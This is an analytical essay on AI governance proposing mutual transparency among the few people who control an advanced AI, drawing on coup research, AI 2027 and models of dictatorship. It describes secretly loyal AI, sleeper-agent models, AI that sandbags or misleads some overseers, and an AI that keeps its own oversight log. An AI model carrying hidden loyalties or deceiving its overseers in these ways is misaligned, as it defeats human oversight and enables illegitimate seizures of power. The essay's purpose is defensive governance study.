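# Mutual Transparency as a Safeguard Against One Member of a Small Group Capturing Advanced AI

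## The danger of one insider taking control, and the proposed safeguard

Mutual transparency is a proposal in AI governance under which every member of a small group in charge of an advanced AI system can see what the others do with it, to keep any one of them from taking it over. It addresses a fairly narrow case, in which a few people already control the most capable AI. As far as the public record shows, no company or government has a complete arrangement like this, so the argument for it has to draw on partial practices at AI companies, models and written scenarios, and analogies with older institutions.

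The *controlling group* of an advanced AI system is the few people who together decide how it is trained, modified and used. At a company, that could mean the chief executive, some senior staff and the board. In a state project, it could mean a head of government with a few ministers and generals, and a partnership between state and company would mix the two. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a few people could use AI to seize a country. They expect the threat to come mostly from the kinds of people who could belong to a controlling group: leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

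*Capture* means that one member gains control of the AI and the others no longer have the means to reverse it. A chief executive who wins a vote or bullies colleagues into a bad decision has gained influence, but the colleagues can take it back later. To capture the AI, a member might copy the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, since whoever holds them can run and modify it. Or the member might rewrite the *model specification*, the document that sets out how an AI should behave and whom it should obey, so that one person's orders override everyone else's. A member could also capture the AI by controlling the training process or the computers that run it.

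Capture is a smaller event than a coup against a state, though it could be a step toward one. Researchers have written mostly about coups, but some planners also take capture seriously. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) is a proposal for a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It lists internal power grabs among the situations that need a detailed response plan, along with theft of model weights and threats of military action.

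### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and any of these soldiers, officials and engineers may refuse, stall or talk to the press. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where discontent after a military coup spread so widely through society that the soldiers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government.

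Plotters also depend on what soldiers believe about each other. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* for this point. Most soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so plotters try to make everyone expect them to win. They capture a radio station and announce their victory, or they gather the senior officers, declare that everyone present has agreed, and count on nobody objecting. A minority can succeed this way because the members of the majority do not know how the rest of them feel. By analogy, a controlling group of eight people in one room looks open to the same bluff.

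Capable AI would reduce this dependence on others. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said that launching a coup, running Amazon or invading a country takes a great many willing people, and that the need for their willingness limits how extreme the project can be. She expects this limit to disappear once AI systems can do the work. Davidson told AXRP that it could be enough for a tenth of the AI systems to be secretly loyal, provided the other nine tenths did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

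Inside an AI company, the restraint works on a smaller scale. A chief executive who wants to tamper with a model has to ask engineers to do it, and an engineer can refuse or warn a board member. If AI systems do the engineering, there may be no human to ask. The other members of the controlling group are then among the last people able to object, and they can do so only if they know about the tampering.

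### Three ways for AI to serve one person

Forethought's report sorts the danger into three risk factors, one of which is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. Leaders have legitimate authority and can give ordinary reasons for wanting obedient systems, so they don't need to hide this loyalty. The report describes a hypothetical company that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some staff want the system to have ethical limits too, but management argues that these would harm productivity, and prevails. The system will then follow unethical instructions if they are legal, which could include building a hidden allegiance into the next model. A war or other emergency makes such choices easier to push through, because fewer people have time to scrutinise them.

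A hidden allegiance of that kind is called a *secret loyalty*. Somebody has trained the AI to serve one person or group while it appears to serve the institution. AI systems help to build their successors, so one compromised generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, until systems that carry it run inside government and the armed forces. Researchers have already built demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that hide their aims until they can act on them. In April 2025 Davidson and his co-authors still thought it would be very difficult to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system, because the training took a lot of technical work and colleagues would notice. They expected this to become easier as AI took over the research. Detection methods will improve too, and they do not claim that secret loyalties will necessarily escape detection. But they worry that auditors will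 have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to the model's internals and training data.

A member with exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design can gain the upper hand over the others, even if the AI has no special loyalty to that member. Forethought expects access to narrow over time, partly because rising costs will leave fewer projects at the frontier. Within a project, staff may also lose access as the models become more dangerous, or as AI takes over the jobs they needed it for. Meanwhile, an executive can demand unmonitored use by citing productivity or legal liability, and a head of state can do the same by citing national security.

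These factors reinforce each other. Openly loyal AI can plant a secret loyalty, and exclusive access to AI that is good at research helps hide it. A secretly loyal AI can also create exclusive access by giving its master full effort while underperforming for everyone else or misleading them. A controlling group would find this hard to spot, since eight members with identical accounts would appear to have equal access.

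Nobody can say with much confidence how likely any of this is. The report concerns systems far more capable than those of spring 2025, and it relies on argument and invented scenarios. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guess that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%, assuming AI does not itself take over.

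A good objection is that almost everyone, including most powerful people, would lose if one person captured the AI, so they should band together to prevent it. Hadshar grants this in her conversation with Qureshi, but answers that events may move too fast for them, other crises may distract them, the winner may buy them off, or they may not notice. Mutual transparency most directly addresses the failure to notice. It might also give members more time to act, but it does little about a member who has already been bought off.

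### A quarrel among founders and a fictional committee

This worry played a part in a dispute among OpenAI's founders in 2017, when they were negotiating over turning the small nonprofit laboratory into a company. Elon Musk proposed a board structure under which he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He added that this would change quickly, and that on a board of sixteen he would have about a quarter of the influence. A week later, on 20 September, his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman emailed him and Sam Altman, the fourth party to the talks. They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever his current intentions. They wrote that it was a bad idea to "create a structure where you could become a dictator if ...". Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over.

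OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while Musk was suing the company, so one party to the dispute chose the surrounding material. The email came out in the court case, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

Musk had argued that his colleagues' greatest power was their ability to leave. Brockman and Sutskever disagreed, because once the company was really on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual. In other words, they doubted that their *power to retaliate*, the other members' ability to punish or remove a member who breaks the agreement, would last. They also admitted that they had kept their concerns quiet for fear of harming the relationship, and they told Altman that they did not understand his motives either. All four could see the proposed board seats, but they could not have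 learned in advance from any record of actions what the others would do with control once they had it.

Something close to mutual transparency appears in the scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In one of its two endings the US government merges rival AI projects into a fictional company, OpenBrain, and an Oversight Committee takes charge. It has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, the President among them, and a few of these people fantasise about taking over the world. The committee therefore adopts some rules:

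- Any change to the model specification needs sign-off from the full committee.
- Orders that the committee has formally approved outrank the orders of any single leader.
- Every member, with staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of all interactions with the models, apart from consumers' data. The purpose is to deny members the AI's help in plotting against each other.

Later in the story, an election approaches and the members favour different candidates, but the logs prevent any of them from getting campaign advice from the AI in secret. They settle on equal access for both major parties, partly out of principle and partly because someone might blow the whistle. The committee still ends up in control of superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans in every field. Kokotajlo and his colleagues doubt that this could last. They write that the committee would sooner or later have to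 surrender its power or use the AI to subvert democracy, possibly after a purge of some members. They present the ending as a forecast and do not recommend it. Their follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, aims to spread the technology's power widely, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists concentrated AI power in countries and companies among the problems that the plan's slower timeline should reduce.

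Alex Kastner's scenario for the AI Futures Project also has a committee, but the chief executive makes the AI secretly loyal to himself before the government sets the committee up. The members vote on company decisions and believe they share power, while the AI works for one of them. Nothing they could learn about each other's conduct after the committee was formed would reveal the AI's secret loyalty, so the date a transparency arrangement starts matters as much as its rules.

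### Mutual transparency and its neighbours

A real arrangement would center on a *shared log*, a record of actions on the AI that all members can read and none can alter alone. It would also include equal access to information and rules that require a second person. *Multi-party authorization* is a technical rule that allows an action only if a set number of people approve it. The *two-person rule* forbids anyone to be alone with, or act alone on, a dangerous object or secret. Both rules divide control, and they also help transparency because the second person is a witness.

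Public transparency opens the work to everyone, unlike mutual transparency, which opens it only to the group's members. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for near-total openness about AI research, with the model weights locked away even from the researchers. A controlling group could hide nothing from its own members and still tell the public nothing. A company can also publish long safety reports while its board has no idea what the chief executive asks the AI to do.

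In an outside audit, the inspectors are people who have no share in control. One option in the *AI 2040 transparency plan* would place auditors inside a secure datacenter and bar them from sending any information out, so everyone else would have to take their word. Under mutual transparency, the members inspect each other themselves. They have a strong personal interest in what they find, but are probably less skilled at finding it than professional auditors.

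Shared control concerns who makes decisions. Forethought lists transparency and the distribution of decision-making authority as separate measures, reasoning that transparency lets people notice a danger while authority lets them act on it. A group can have either without the other. For example, a board may be able to veto every new model but not see how its chair uses the current one, and a member who can see all the logs may have no vote.

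### The three jobs

Mutual transparency is supposed to deter a member from attempting capture, reveal a breach in time, and reassure the members about each other.

Deterrence depends on the insider expecting colleagues to see the breach and be able to respond. Researchers use models of power-sharing to study when that is enough. Forethought gives a reason to think that even a removable safeguard helps. Many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so taking away those opportunities could prevent most attempts, even though a determined leader might get around the safeguard.

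Revealing a breach can prevent capture only if the other members have enough time to respond between the first visible step and the point of no return. Capture is irreversible by definition, so even an accurate log fails if it shows the breach a day too late. AI systems that work much faster than people would shorten the time available.

Members of a small group may try to seize control because they fear a rival will do it first, even if none of them wants a dictatorship. In a footnote to *AI 2027*, committee members reason that the longer they wait, the more likely the President is to make the AIs loyal to him personally, so they have to act before he does. The President reasons the same way about the chief executive. A member who can check that no rival is preparing to seize control has less reason to act first. The check can backfire, though, because innocent and hostile work often look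 alike. Forethought points out that searching for software vulnerabilities is the first step towards both patching and exploiting them. A log full of such searches might alarm members who would have felt safe without it.

These safeguards could all fail together. If the AI secretly serves one member, and the same AI keeps the log, summarises it for the others and advises them on what to approve, then none of those three safeguards protects them. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault defeats several safeguards that people had assumed were independent. Such failures are a particular danger wherever the AI helps to guard itself.

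### Older experience with the same problem

Three bodies of experience can help test the idea, though none closely matches the case of AI. Dictators have had to share power with allies who might turn on them, but those allies could seek support from soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace. Some states have had a *collegial executive*, a government headed by several people of equal rank, but its members worked through human staff who could object or leak, whereas a controlling group might work through AI that answers to only one member. Two-person rules have long protected nuclear weapons and secret codes, but an AI, unlike a warhead or a code, may be working for one of the two people who guard it.

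## Checking whether being seen would deter anyone

A group planning a mutual transparency arrangement should first work out what its members could do to a colleague they caught cheating. If they could do nothing, a shared log would be wasted effort, since someone with nothing to fear from colleagues has little reason to mind being watched. Nobody has tested this on people who control advanced AI. The closest research is political science about dictators and the allies who help them rule. Much of it uses game-theoretic models, in which each player chooses what is best for themselves given what the others will do.

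Dictators make a useful comparison because, as Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) point out in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, no independent court can make a dictator keep a promise to his allies. Any bargain between them therefore rests on what each side can do to the other. The paper cites a count of leadership changes in dictatorships from 1946 to 2008, in which almost half involved the military and about a third involved open violence. The controlling group of an AI company is still subject to courts, but a group at the top of a state might not be.

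### Gaining power by stealth

*Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models a dictator who governs with a ruling coalition and can use his position to take power from it. He might, for example, give a loyal officer command of the capital's garrison or move a budget into his own office. His allies see such moves only imperfectly. They can deter him only by threatening a coup, but a coup is dangerous and may fail, so they won't stage one over every suspicion.

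That leaves the dictator room to take a little at a time. In what Svolik calls a contested dictatorship, the allies are still strong enough to hold him back by threatening a coup. If he gets away with enough small grabs, a coup becomes hopeless and the allies stop threatening one, which Svolik calls an established dictatorship. In Gehlbach and colleagues' summary of the model, this is possible because the allies have poor information about what the dictator does and he cannot bind himself to a promise. Mutual transparency would deal with the poor information, but it would not by itself make anyone's promises binding.

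There has to be a penalty for breaking the promise. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) says that a ruler shares power only if the deal shifts some power to the other side, so that he loses something by going back on it. It calls a deal that shifts no power a "pure spoils transfer". For instance, many oil-rich states on the Arabian Peninsula give citizens well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the citizens gain no power over the ruler. By analogy, permission to read a log could be a pure spoils transfer. If a chief executive lets seven colleagues read it but can withdraw the permission whenever it becomes inconvenient, the colleagues gain no power over the chief executive.

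Meng and colleagues describe two ways to enforce a deal. The first relies on institutions. The ruler hands over control of some decisions or gives an outside body the power to enforce the terms. This works badly where institutions are weak, because a ruler who can ignore the institution can also ignore whatever he promised through it. The second is for the other side to have force of its own, such as command of troops, but allies strong enough to defend their share may also be strong enough to overthrow the ruler. A controlling group would face the same difficulty. A member who holds the switch that cuts power to the datacenter can stop a plot, but can also threaten a shutdown to extract concessions from everyone else.

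### A ruler who can lie about what there is to share

In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2013), Carles Boix and Milan Svolik give a formula linking information and force. They describe a ruler who has promised his allies a share of the spoils of power, but only he can see how much there is to share. In normal times he may claim that times are bad and keep everything. The allies can respond only by rebelling, which may fail. Shared institutions, such as a legislature, a party or an advisory council, let the allies learn how much there is.

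For AI, the equivalent lie would be about what a member did and why. Suppose a member runs the most capable model overnight with monitoring switched off, then says an urgent security flaw needed fixing. Sometimes that will be true, but without a shared log the other members cannot tell whether it is.

The model uses four quantities:

- b is the share of the spoils that the ruler has promised to the allies.
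- p is the chance that times are normal, so that there is something to share.
- φ (phi) is the chance that a rebellion succeeds.
- δ (delta) is the ruler's patience. At δ = 0.9, a reward in the next period is worth 90% of the same reward now.

A little bookkeeping shows where the result comes from. Count the spoils of a normal period as 1 and those of a bad period as 0, and let V be the value to the ruler of still being in power next period. If he shares in a normal period, he gets 1 − b now and δV from the future. If he keeps everything, he gets 1 + δV, but only if he survives the rebellion, which has a chance of 1 − φ. So he shares when

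1 − b + δV ≥ (1 − φ)(1 + δV),

which simplifies to

φδV ≥ b − φ.

The left side is what he expects to lose in the future by cheating, and the right side is his gain from cheating today, allowing for the chance that the rebels take today's spoils too.

Information matters because it changes V. When the allies can see the truth, they rebel only if he has cheated them. An honest ruler never faces a rebellion, and V = p(1 − b)/(1 − δ). When they cannot see it, they have to rebel every time he claims that there is nothing to share, since otherwise he would always claim it. An honest ruler then has a chance of φ(1 − p) of losing power in every period through sheer bad luck. His future is worth less, so he has less to lose by cheating. Putting each value of V into the inequality gives Boix and Svolik's two conditions for honest sharing. Without shared information, the ruler's patience must satisfy

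δ ≥ (b − φ) / ((1 − φ)(b − φ(1 − p))),

and with shared information it must satisfy

δ ≥ (b − φ) / (b − φ + φp(1 − b)).

Both conditions apply when φ is smaller than b. If φ is at least as large as b, the risk to today's spoils is enough to make even a ruler who cares nothing about the future share.

Suppose the ruler has promised half the spoils and conditions are normal half the time, so b = p = 0.5. The table gives the minimum patience at which he shares honestly.

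| Chance that a rebellion succeeds (φ) | Patience needed without shared information | Patience needed with shared information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the allies have a 30% chance of winning (φ = 0.3), a ruler whose patience is 0.75 shares if they can see what he does and cheats if they can't. At φ = 0.1, he cheats either way. In this example, the allies' strength matters more than how much they can see. Allies with a 30% chance of winning can restrain any ruler whose patience is at least 0.82 even if they see nothing, but with a 10% chance they need a ruler whose patience is at least 0.94, even if they see everything.

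The weaker allies could still get an honest deal by settling for less. If φ is 0.1 and the ruler has promised only 15% of the spoils, the threshold with shared information falls to 0.54. But it is unclear what 15% of the control over an AI would mean if one person could override the rest.

Shared information also helps an honest ruler, so he has a reason to accept it. At φ = 0.3, an honest ruler whose allies cannot see the truth has a 15% chance of losing power in each period. If his patience is 0.9, ruling is then worth about 1.06 to him, compared with 2.5 when his allies can see the truth. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, reaches a similar conclusion about how leaders recruit supporters. A leader who answers to nobody can attract only limited support, because supporters expect him to stop paying them once he has won. He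 does better by organising them into a court that could bring him down. A powerful member of a controlling group might accept a shared log for the same reason, but only while that member still needs the others.

### When AI takes over what the allies supplied

A ruler's allies can rebel successfully because they have something the ruler needs, such as troops, money or officials who will carry out orders. Boix and Svolik conclude that institutions become ineffective or break down once power within the coalition is so lopsided that nobody believes the threat of rebellion.

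Their paper is about dictatorships, so applying its formula to AI is an extrapolation. Suppose that AI has replaced everything the other members used to supply, and that φ has fallen to 0. Both thresholds then become b/b, which is 1. Anyone who prefers a reward today to the same reward later has a δ below 1, so nobody meets the condition. The member cheats with or without a perfect log, although the log lets the others see it happen.

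A real controlling group would probably be in a somewhat better position, because courts, police, a board with legal powers and staff who can quit would all keep φ above zero for some time. The greater danger may be that φ falls slowly as AI takes over the jobs that gave the other members their leverage. An arrangement that restrained everyone when they signed it could then stop doing so without any member breaking a rule. In 2017, two of OpenAI's founders raised the same doubt about the threat to quit. A group that took this doubt seriously would estimate φ again whenever AI took over another of those jobs.

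For a controlling group, φ is the chance that the others notice the cheating in time multiplied by the chance that they then succeed in stopping it. A shared log therefore helps very little if the others are unlikely to be able to stop the culprit. Suppose the log raises the chance of noticing from 20% to 95%. φ rises from 0.18 to about 0.86 if the others can stop a culprit nine times out of ten, but only from 0.02 to just under 0.1 if they can do so one time in ten.

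Boix and Svolik's model is too optimistic for this purpose in one respect. In the model, a ruler who survives a rebellion returns to the old bargain in the next period, whereas capture is permanent. Suppose a member who cheats successfully keeps everything for good. The member's patience then no longer affects the choice. Sharing gives the member a fraction 1 − b of all present and future spoils for certain, and cheating gives all of them with probability 1 − φ, so the member shares only if φ is at least b. One of eight equal partners gives up seven eighths of the total by sharing, so the other seven would need at least an 87.5% chance of stopping a capture to deter it.

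Punishment lowers that figure. If failure would hurt the member as much as sole control would please them, the required chance halves, to about 44%. The arithmetic also assumes that the member cares only about expected winnings. Many people would turn down an even bet between sole control of an AI and a long prison sentence, and some would not want sole control at any odds. The figures are best read as a guide to the worst sort of member, though that is the member the arrangement has to stop.

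Gehlbach and colleagues reach a similar result with a leader and two supporters, whom they call notables. The leader faces a challenge in each of two periods. He survives for certain if both notables help him, with probability λ if only one does, and not at all if neither does. They would not help without pay, so he promises them wages, but he decides whether to pay only after they have helped. Without a shared forum such as a legislature, each notable sees only their own wage, so the leader can pay one, cheat the other and still survive the second challenge with probability λ. With the forum, both see the cheating and desert him.

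Some invented numbers show when the forum makes a difference. Suppose helping costs a notable 1 in each period, a notable who stands by the leader to the end gains 1.2, and survival is worth 2 to the leader. Each notable then needs a wage of at least 0.8 to make helping twice worthwhile. If the leader pays both, he keeps 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. At λ = 0.7, secretly cheating one leaves him with an expected 0.7 × 2 − 0.8 = 0.6, so he does it, and a forum would have stopped him.

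With these numbers, the forum helps only if λ lies between 0.6 and about 0.83. A weaker leader is honest anyway because he cannot risk losing even one supporter. A stronger one is so likely to survive that each notable does better to keep helping him, however badly he has treated them. An AI that could do an absent supporter's work would raise λ. If it raised λ from 0.7 to 0.9, the same forum would no longer restrain the leader.

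Strength can decide the outcome even when nobody hides anything. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors in which everyone knows how strong everyone else is, and any subgroup stronger than the remaining members can expel them. Three people with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 stay together. None can beat the other two, and no pair will expel the third, because the weaker of the pair would be expelled next. If a fourth person with a strength of 10 joins, the original three unite to remove the newcomer. Acemoglu's team compares this to the Soviet leadership's removal of the security chief Lavrentii Beria after Stalin's death. But if AI raised the strongest of the original three from 5 to 8, that person could expel both colleagues in full view.

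### Evidence from real dictatorships

Research on real dictatorships is mixed. Gehlbach and colleagues cite a finding by the political scientist Gary Cox that multi-party elections discourage violent changes of leader in autocracies. According to Meng and colleagues, scholars of authoritarian stability usually stress that sharing power helps a regime survive because it makes the ruler's promises more believable. Most researchers on conflict and civil–military relations see sharing power as dangerous for the ruler, since an ally who gains control of some security forces can use them in a coup. Meng and colleagues call the overall effect on leaders' survival ambiguous.

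The more favourable findings fit the idea that allies who can see what the ruler is doing have less reason to rebel, but they are fairly weak evidence that a shared log would work among people who control an AI.

The data are observational. Nobody assigned elections or legislatures to dictators at random, and whatever led a dictator to allow them may also have protected him from coups. Timoneda (2020) argues that when a dictator feels weak, he brings more people into his coalition, which reduces the relative power of anyone plotting against him. The dictator then sets up visible institutions to advertise his support, which discourages would-be plotters. Timoneda illustrates this with Rafael Trujillo, who took over the Dominican Republic in 1930 and ruled for about thirty years. This explanation has little to do with allies monitoring the ruler. The institutions still work by spreading information,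 but the information is about the ruler's strength, and it restrains his rivals.

Elections and legislatures are also crude proxies for transparency. Some legislatures learn a good deal about what the ruler is doing, while others only endorse the ruler's decisions. Many also hand out rewards. Meng and colleagues cite research that describes legislative elections in Jordan as mainly a contest over patronage. A member with a good salary and access to the budget might stay loyal without learning anything about the ruler's conduct. The ruler may also decide who learns what, which an average over all legislatures would hide.

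The most serious problem is that studies of survival and turnover measure whether a leader stayed in office, while a controlling group would want to know whether his allies kept him from grabbing power. Coups should be rare where rulers keep their promises and their allies can see it, but also in Svolik's established dictatorships, where the ruler has already taken so much power that nobody dares to attempt one. If one member of the group had captured an AI years ago and met no resistance since, the group would look like a success on this measure.

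*Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo, 2023) comes closer to modeling the outcome that matters for capture. It defines a ruler's power as his chance of defeating the opposition if a conflict breaks out, and lets that chance change over time. The opposition gets opportunities to fight, and the ruler gets opportunities to grab more power, up to a limit set by circumstances. Power-sharing agreements in the model are fragile and always carry some risk of conflict, because a ruler who accepts limits on his power now may reverse them later. The model is theoretical, so it does not supply the missing data on real power grabs.

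### Full information and conflict

Conflict may break out even if the log works perfectly and the other members are still strong enough to act on it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why, mainly using the case of war between states. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some peaceful division that each would prefer to fighting. Many researchers had blamed the failure to find it on poor information, because states may misjudge or lie about their strength and resolve.

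In a simple version of the bargaining, good information does lead to peace. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20% of the territory's value, so the first state expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting. If the second state knows this, it can offer 0.48 and keep 0.52, which is 0.2 more than the 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 it would expect from fighting. That gain equals the value the war would have destroyed. The claim that mutual transparency would reassure the members about each other relies on much the same logic.

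The logic fails when power is shifting quickly. Today's stronger side will hold back only if the rising side promises it a good share of the future. But once the rising side is on top, it will want to bargain again, and if the shift is large and fast enough, it is, in Powell's words, "certain to want to renege". Today's stronger side can see this coming, so it fights while it still has the advantage. This can happen even when both sides have all the facts right, because they have no way to make the promise binding.

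Some more invented numbers show how this could happen in a controlling group. Suppose control of the AI is worth 1 a year and the members' patience is 0.9, which makes all present and future control worth 10. A fight over it would destroy a tenth of that value. This year, seven members acting together would have an 80% chance of defeating the eighth, so they can expect 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 from a fight. Next year the eighth member will gain control of a new system, which will cut the others' chance of winning to 10%. From then on the eighth member could expect 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 from a fight, and would leave the others at most 1.9. Even if the seven received everything this year, waiting would be worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1.9, or about 2.7, to them, so they strike now.

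If the others' chance of winning fell only from 80% to 75%, the eighth member could claim just 2.25 next year. Waiting could then be worth as much as 1 + 0.9 × 7.75, or nearly 8, to the others. They expect only 7.2 from fighting, so a peaceful deal exists. The members have the same information in both versions, and only the size of the shift differs.

Powell's main historical case is Britain before the Second World War. In the 1930s British officials were deeply unsure what Hitler wanted, and Britain and France made growing concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As the British became more confident about his aims after Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, they became less willing to accommodate him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the prime minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land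 in the East. Powell also cites the political scientist James Fearon's observation that in long civil wars both sides usually come to understand each other's strength and resolve within a few years, yet they often keep fighting.

If the rival they fear is innocent, a trustworthy log could therefore stop members from striking first, as the committee in *AI 2027* is tempted to do. But if the rival really is about to become unstoppable, the log gives everyone else good reason to act at once. Powell adds that states may fight even without a shift in power, if guarding against a threat forever would cost more than trying to remove it. A group that had to watch one ambitious member indefinitely might reach the same conclusion.

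Concessions can also cause the shift. Powell discusses bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia at the time of the Munich crisis or the Golan Heights in 1967, where the side that gives way is weaker in later bargaining. By analogy, a controlling group might keep the peace by giving an impatient member sole charge of the next training run, but that concession could make all later promises worthless.

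Defenders of transparency can fairly reply that Powell's problem is worst when only fighting can stop the shift in power. Germany's neighbours had no easy way to halt its rearmament, but a controlling group may be able to revoke a password, postpone a training run or put a second person in charge of a computing cluster. If the other members see the shift in the log while it is still incomplete, they can insist on a small correction before a large one is needed. In the invented example, the seven members should object to the eighth taking over the new system while their chance of winning is still 80%.

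Transparency deters a member only if the others watch for growing power as well as broken rules. A member could follow every procedure and still become too strong to remove, because the part of the project that member ran turned out to be the part that mattered. The log might then contain no violations, so it would have to show who controls the computers, who can change the model and whose orders the AI follows. Someone would have to read it early enough for the others to respond. The others would also have to be willing to act, and in a large group each member may prefer to let someone else take the risk.

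## Choosing the members and their powers: lessons from governments run by councils

Whether members act on what they see depends a good deal on who they are and what each of them controls. The founders of a controlling group therefore must make four choices before anyone designs a log: how many members to have, how equal to make their offices, who appoints and removes them, and who commands the staff and the armed force. In a company, the nearest equivalent to armed force is the ability to cut power to the computers, cancel passwords or lock up the model weights.

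The best evidence on how to choose members and their powers comes from states, and it applies to AI only by analogy. The number of seats determines very little by itself. The Swiss Federal Council, the Soviet Politburo of 1922 and China's Central Military Commission of 2022 all had seven members. The Swiss council is still a body of equals after more than 170 years, but the Politburo lost its power to Stalin, and the Chinese commission had only two members left by the autumn of 2026.

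### Switzerland: a president for one year

Each of the seven Federal Councillors runs a government department, and they decide important matters together by majority vote. A different councillor serves as president each year. The president chairs the meetings and can break a tie but cannot give the others orders. In an emergency the president may decide alone, but must then ask the council to approve the decision.

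Parliament elects the councillors one by one for four-year terms. Neither parliament nor the president can dismiss them mid-term, and since 1848 parliament has refused to re-elect only four who wanted to stay. A councillor therefore risks little by annoying the president, who will be an ordinary councillor again the following January.

The councillors see a lot of each other's work. A department that wants a decision sends the others a written proposal, and they can object in writing before the council meets. The Federal Chancellery prepares the meetings and keeps the records for the whole council, and parliament chooses its head. The army has no general in peacetime. Parliament elects one when the country mobilises, as it did in 1914 and 1939.

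Even so, a councillor could hide things. In 1917 the foreign minister, Arthur Hoffmann, secretly explored a separate peace between Germany and Russia without consulting the council. This endangered Swiss neutrality, because such a peace would have freed German troops to fight France. The affair came out when a newspaper published a deciphered telegram, and Hoffmann resigned within days. His colleagues had seen only what he chose to put in his written proposals. A shared log for AI would have the same gap if it recorded members' requests to the group but not what they did in their own departments.

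A Swiss federal councillor who wanted to rule alone would have had to overcome parliament, the cantons, the courts, the press and voters who can force a referendum, so the council's long survival can't be credited to its rotating presidency alone. As far as anyone knows, no councillor has ever tried. The Swiss case is good evidence that equals can govern together for a long time, but it only weakly supports the idea that equality would stop a member who faced no other checks.

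### The Soviet Union: the secretary who chose the voters

The seven full members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, were formally equal too, although Lenin had far more authority than the rest. In April 1922 Joseph Stalin, one of the seven, also became the party's general secretary, which looked like a dull administrative job.

Stalin's office assigned officials to posts across the country, including the secretaries who ran the provinces. Those secretaries strongly influenced who went to party congresses. The congresses elected the Central Committee, which elected the Politburo. By filling these posts, Stalin was gradually choosing the people who would judge his quarrels with his colleagues. The historian Robert Daniels called this the "circular flow of power".

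The general secretary's staff also helped draw up the Politburo's agendas, circulated its papers and handled its coded telegrams. Boris Bazhanov, an assistant of Stalin's who fled abroad in 1928, claimed that Stalin listened in on other leaders' telephone calls. Historians treat Bazhanov's memoirs with caution, but even if this claim is false, Stalin could see much more of his colleagues' business than they could see of his.

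In notes dictated in the winter of 1922–23, Lenin warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power and recommended removing him as General Secretary. Leading party members heard the notes read out in May 1924, after Lenin's death. But Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev feared Leon Trotsky more, so they helped Stalin keep his job and isolate Trotsky. Stalin then joined Nikolai Bukharin to defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev, and by the end of 1929 he had defeated Bukharin too. Each time, his allies thought they were using him against someone more dangerous. Of the six men who had sat with him on the Politburo in 1922, Stalin had four killed, Mikhail Tomsky killed himself when the police were closing in, and Lenin died of illness.

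Stalin's appointments were no secret, but his colleagues failed to notice their combined effect, so more information about secret plots would not have helped them much. By the 1930s the result was obvious. Baturo (2025), in *Personalization and Elite Rhetoric*, describes how Soviet leaders' speeches came to credit Stalin with every achievement, and treats such praise as an observable sign that a ruler has concentrated power. This sign came very late for the other members. The appointments were an earlier sign, and a controlling group could watch for it by checking how many of the project's key staff owe their jobs to a single member. If AI systems do most of the work, the equivalent is to check who chooses the models and writes their instructions.

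After Stalin died in March 1953, his successors announced a return to collective leadership. One of them, Lavrentii Beria, commanded the police, including the Kremlin guards. Nikita Khrushchev sounded out the other leaders one at a time, and on 26 June they denounced Beria at a meeting. They had army officers waiting in a nearby room because Beria controlled everyone else in the building who had a gun. The officers arrested him, held him until dark and then drove him out past his guards.

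Beria's colleagues also needed secrecy to plot against him, and a perfect log of every member's actions would have revealed the plot to him. A transparency arrangement therefore needs to let members discuss a suspected colleague without that colleague present, though conspirators could use the same privacy. Any such meeting should at least leave a record that the excluded member can read later.

Khrushchev's career depended on who had the right to remove him. In June 1957 most of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, voted against him. He answered that only the Central Committee could dismiss the party's first secretary. The defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, sent military aircraft to bring Central Committee members to Moscow, and they backed Khrushchev. In October 1964 his opponents tried again. This time they won over the Central Committee and the head of the KGB before calling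 him back from holiday and removing him. The new leaders agreed that nobody should again run both the party and the government.

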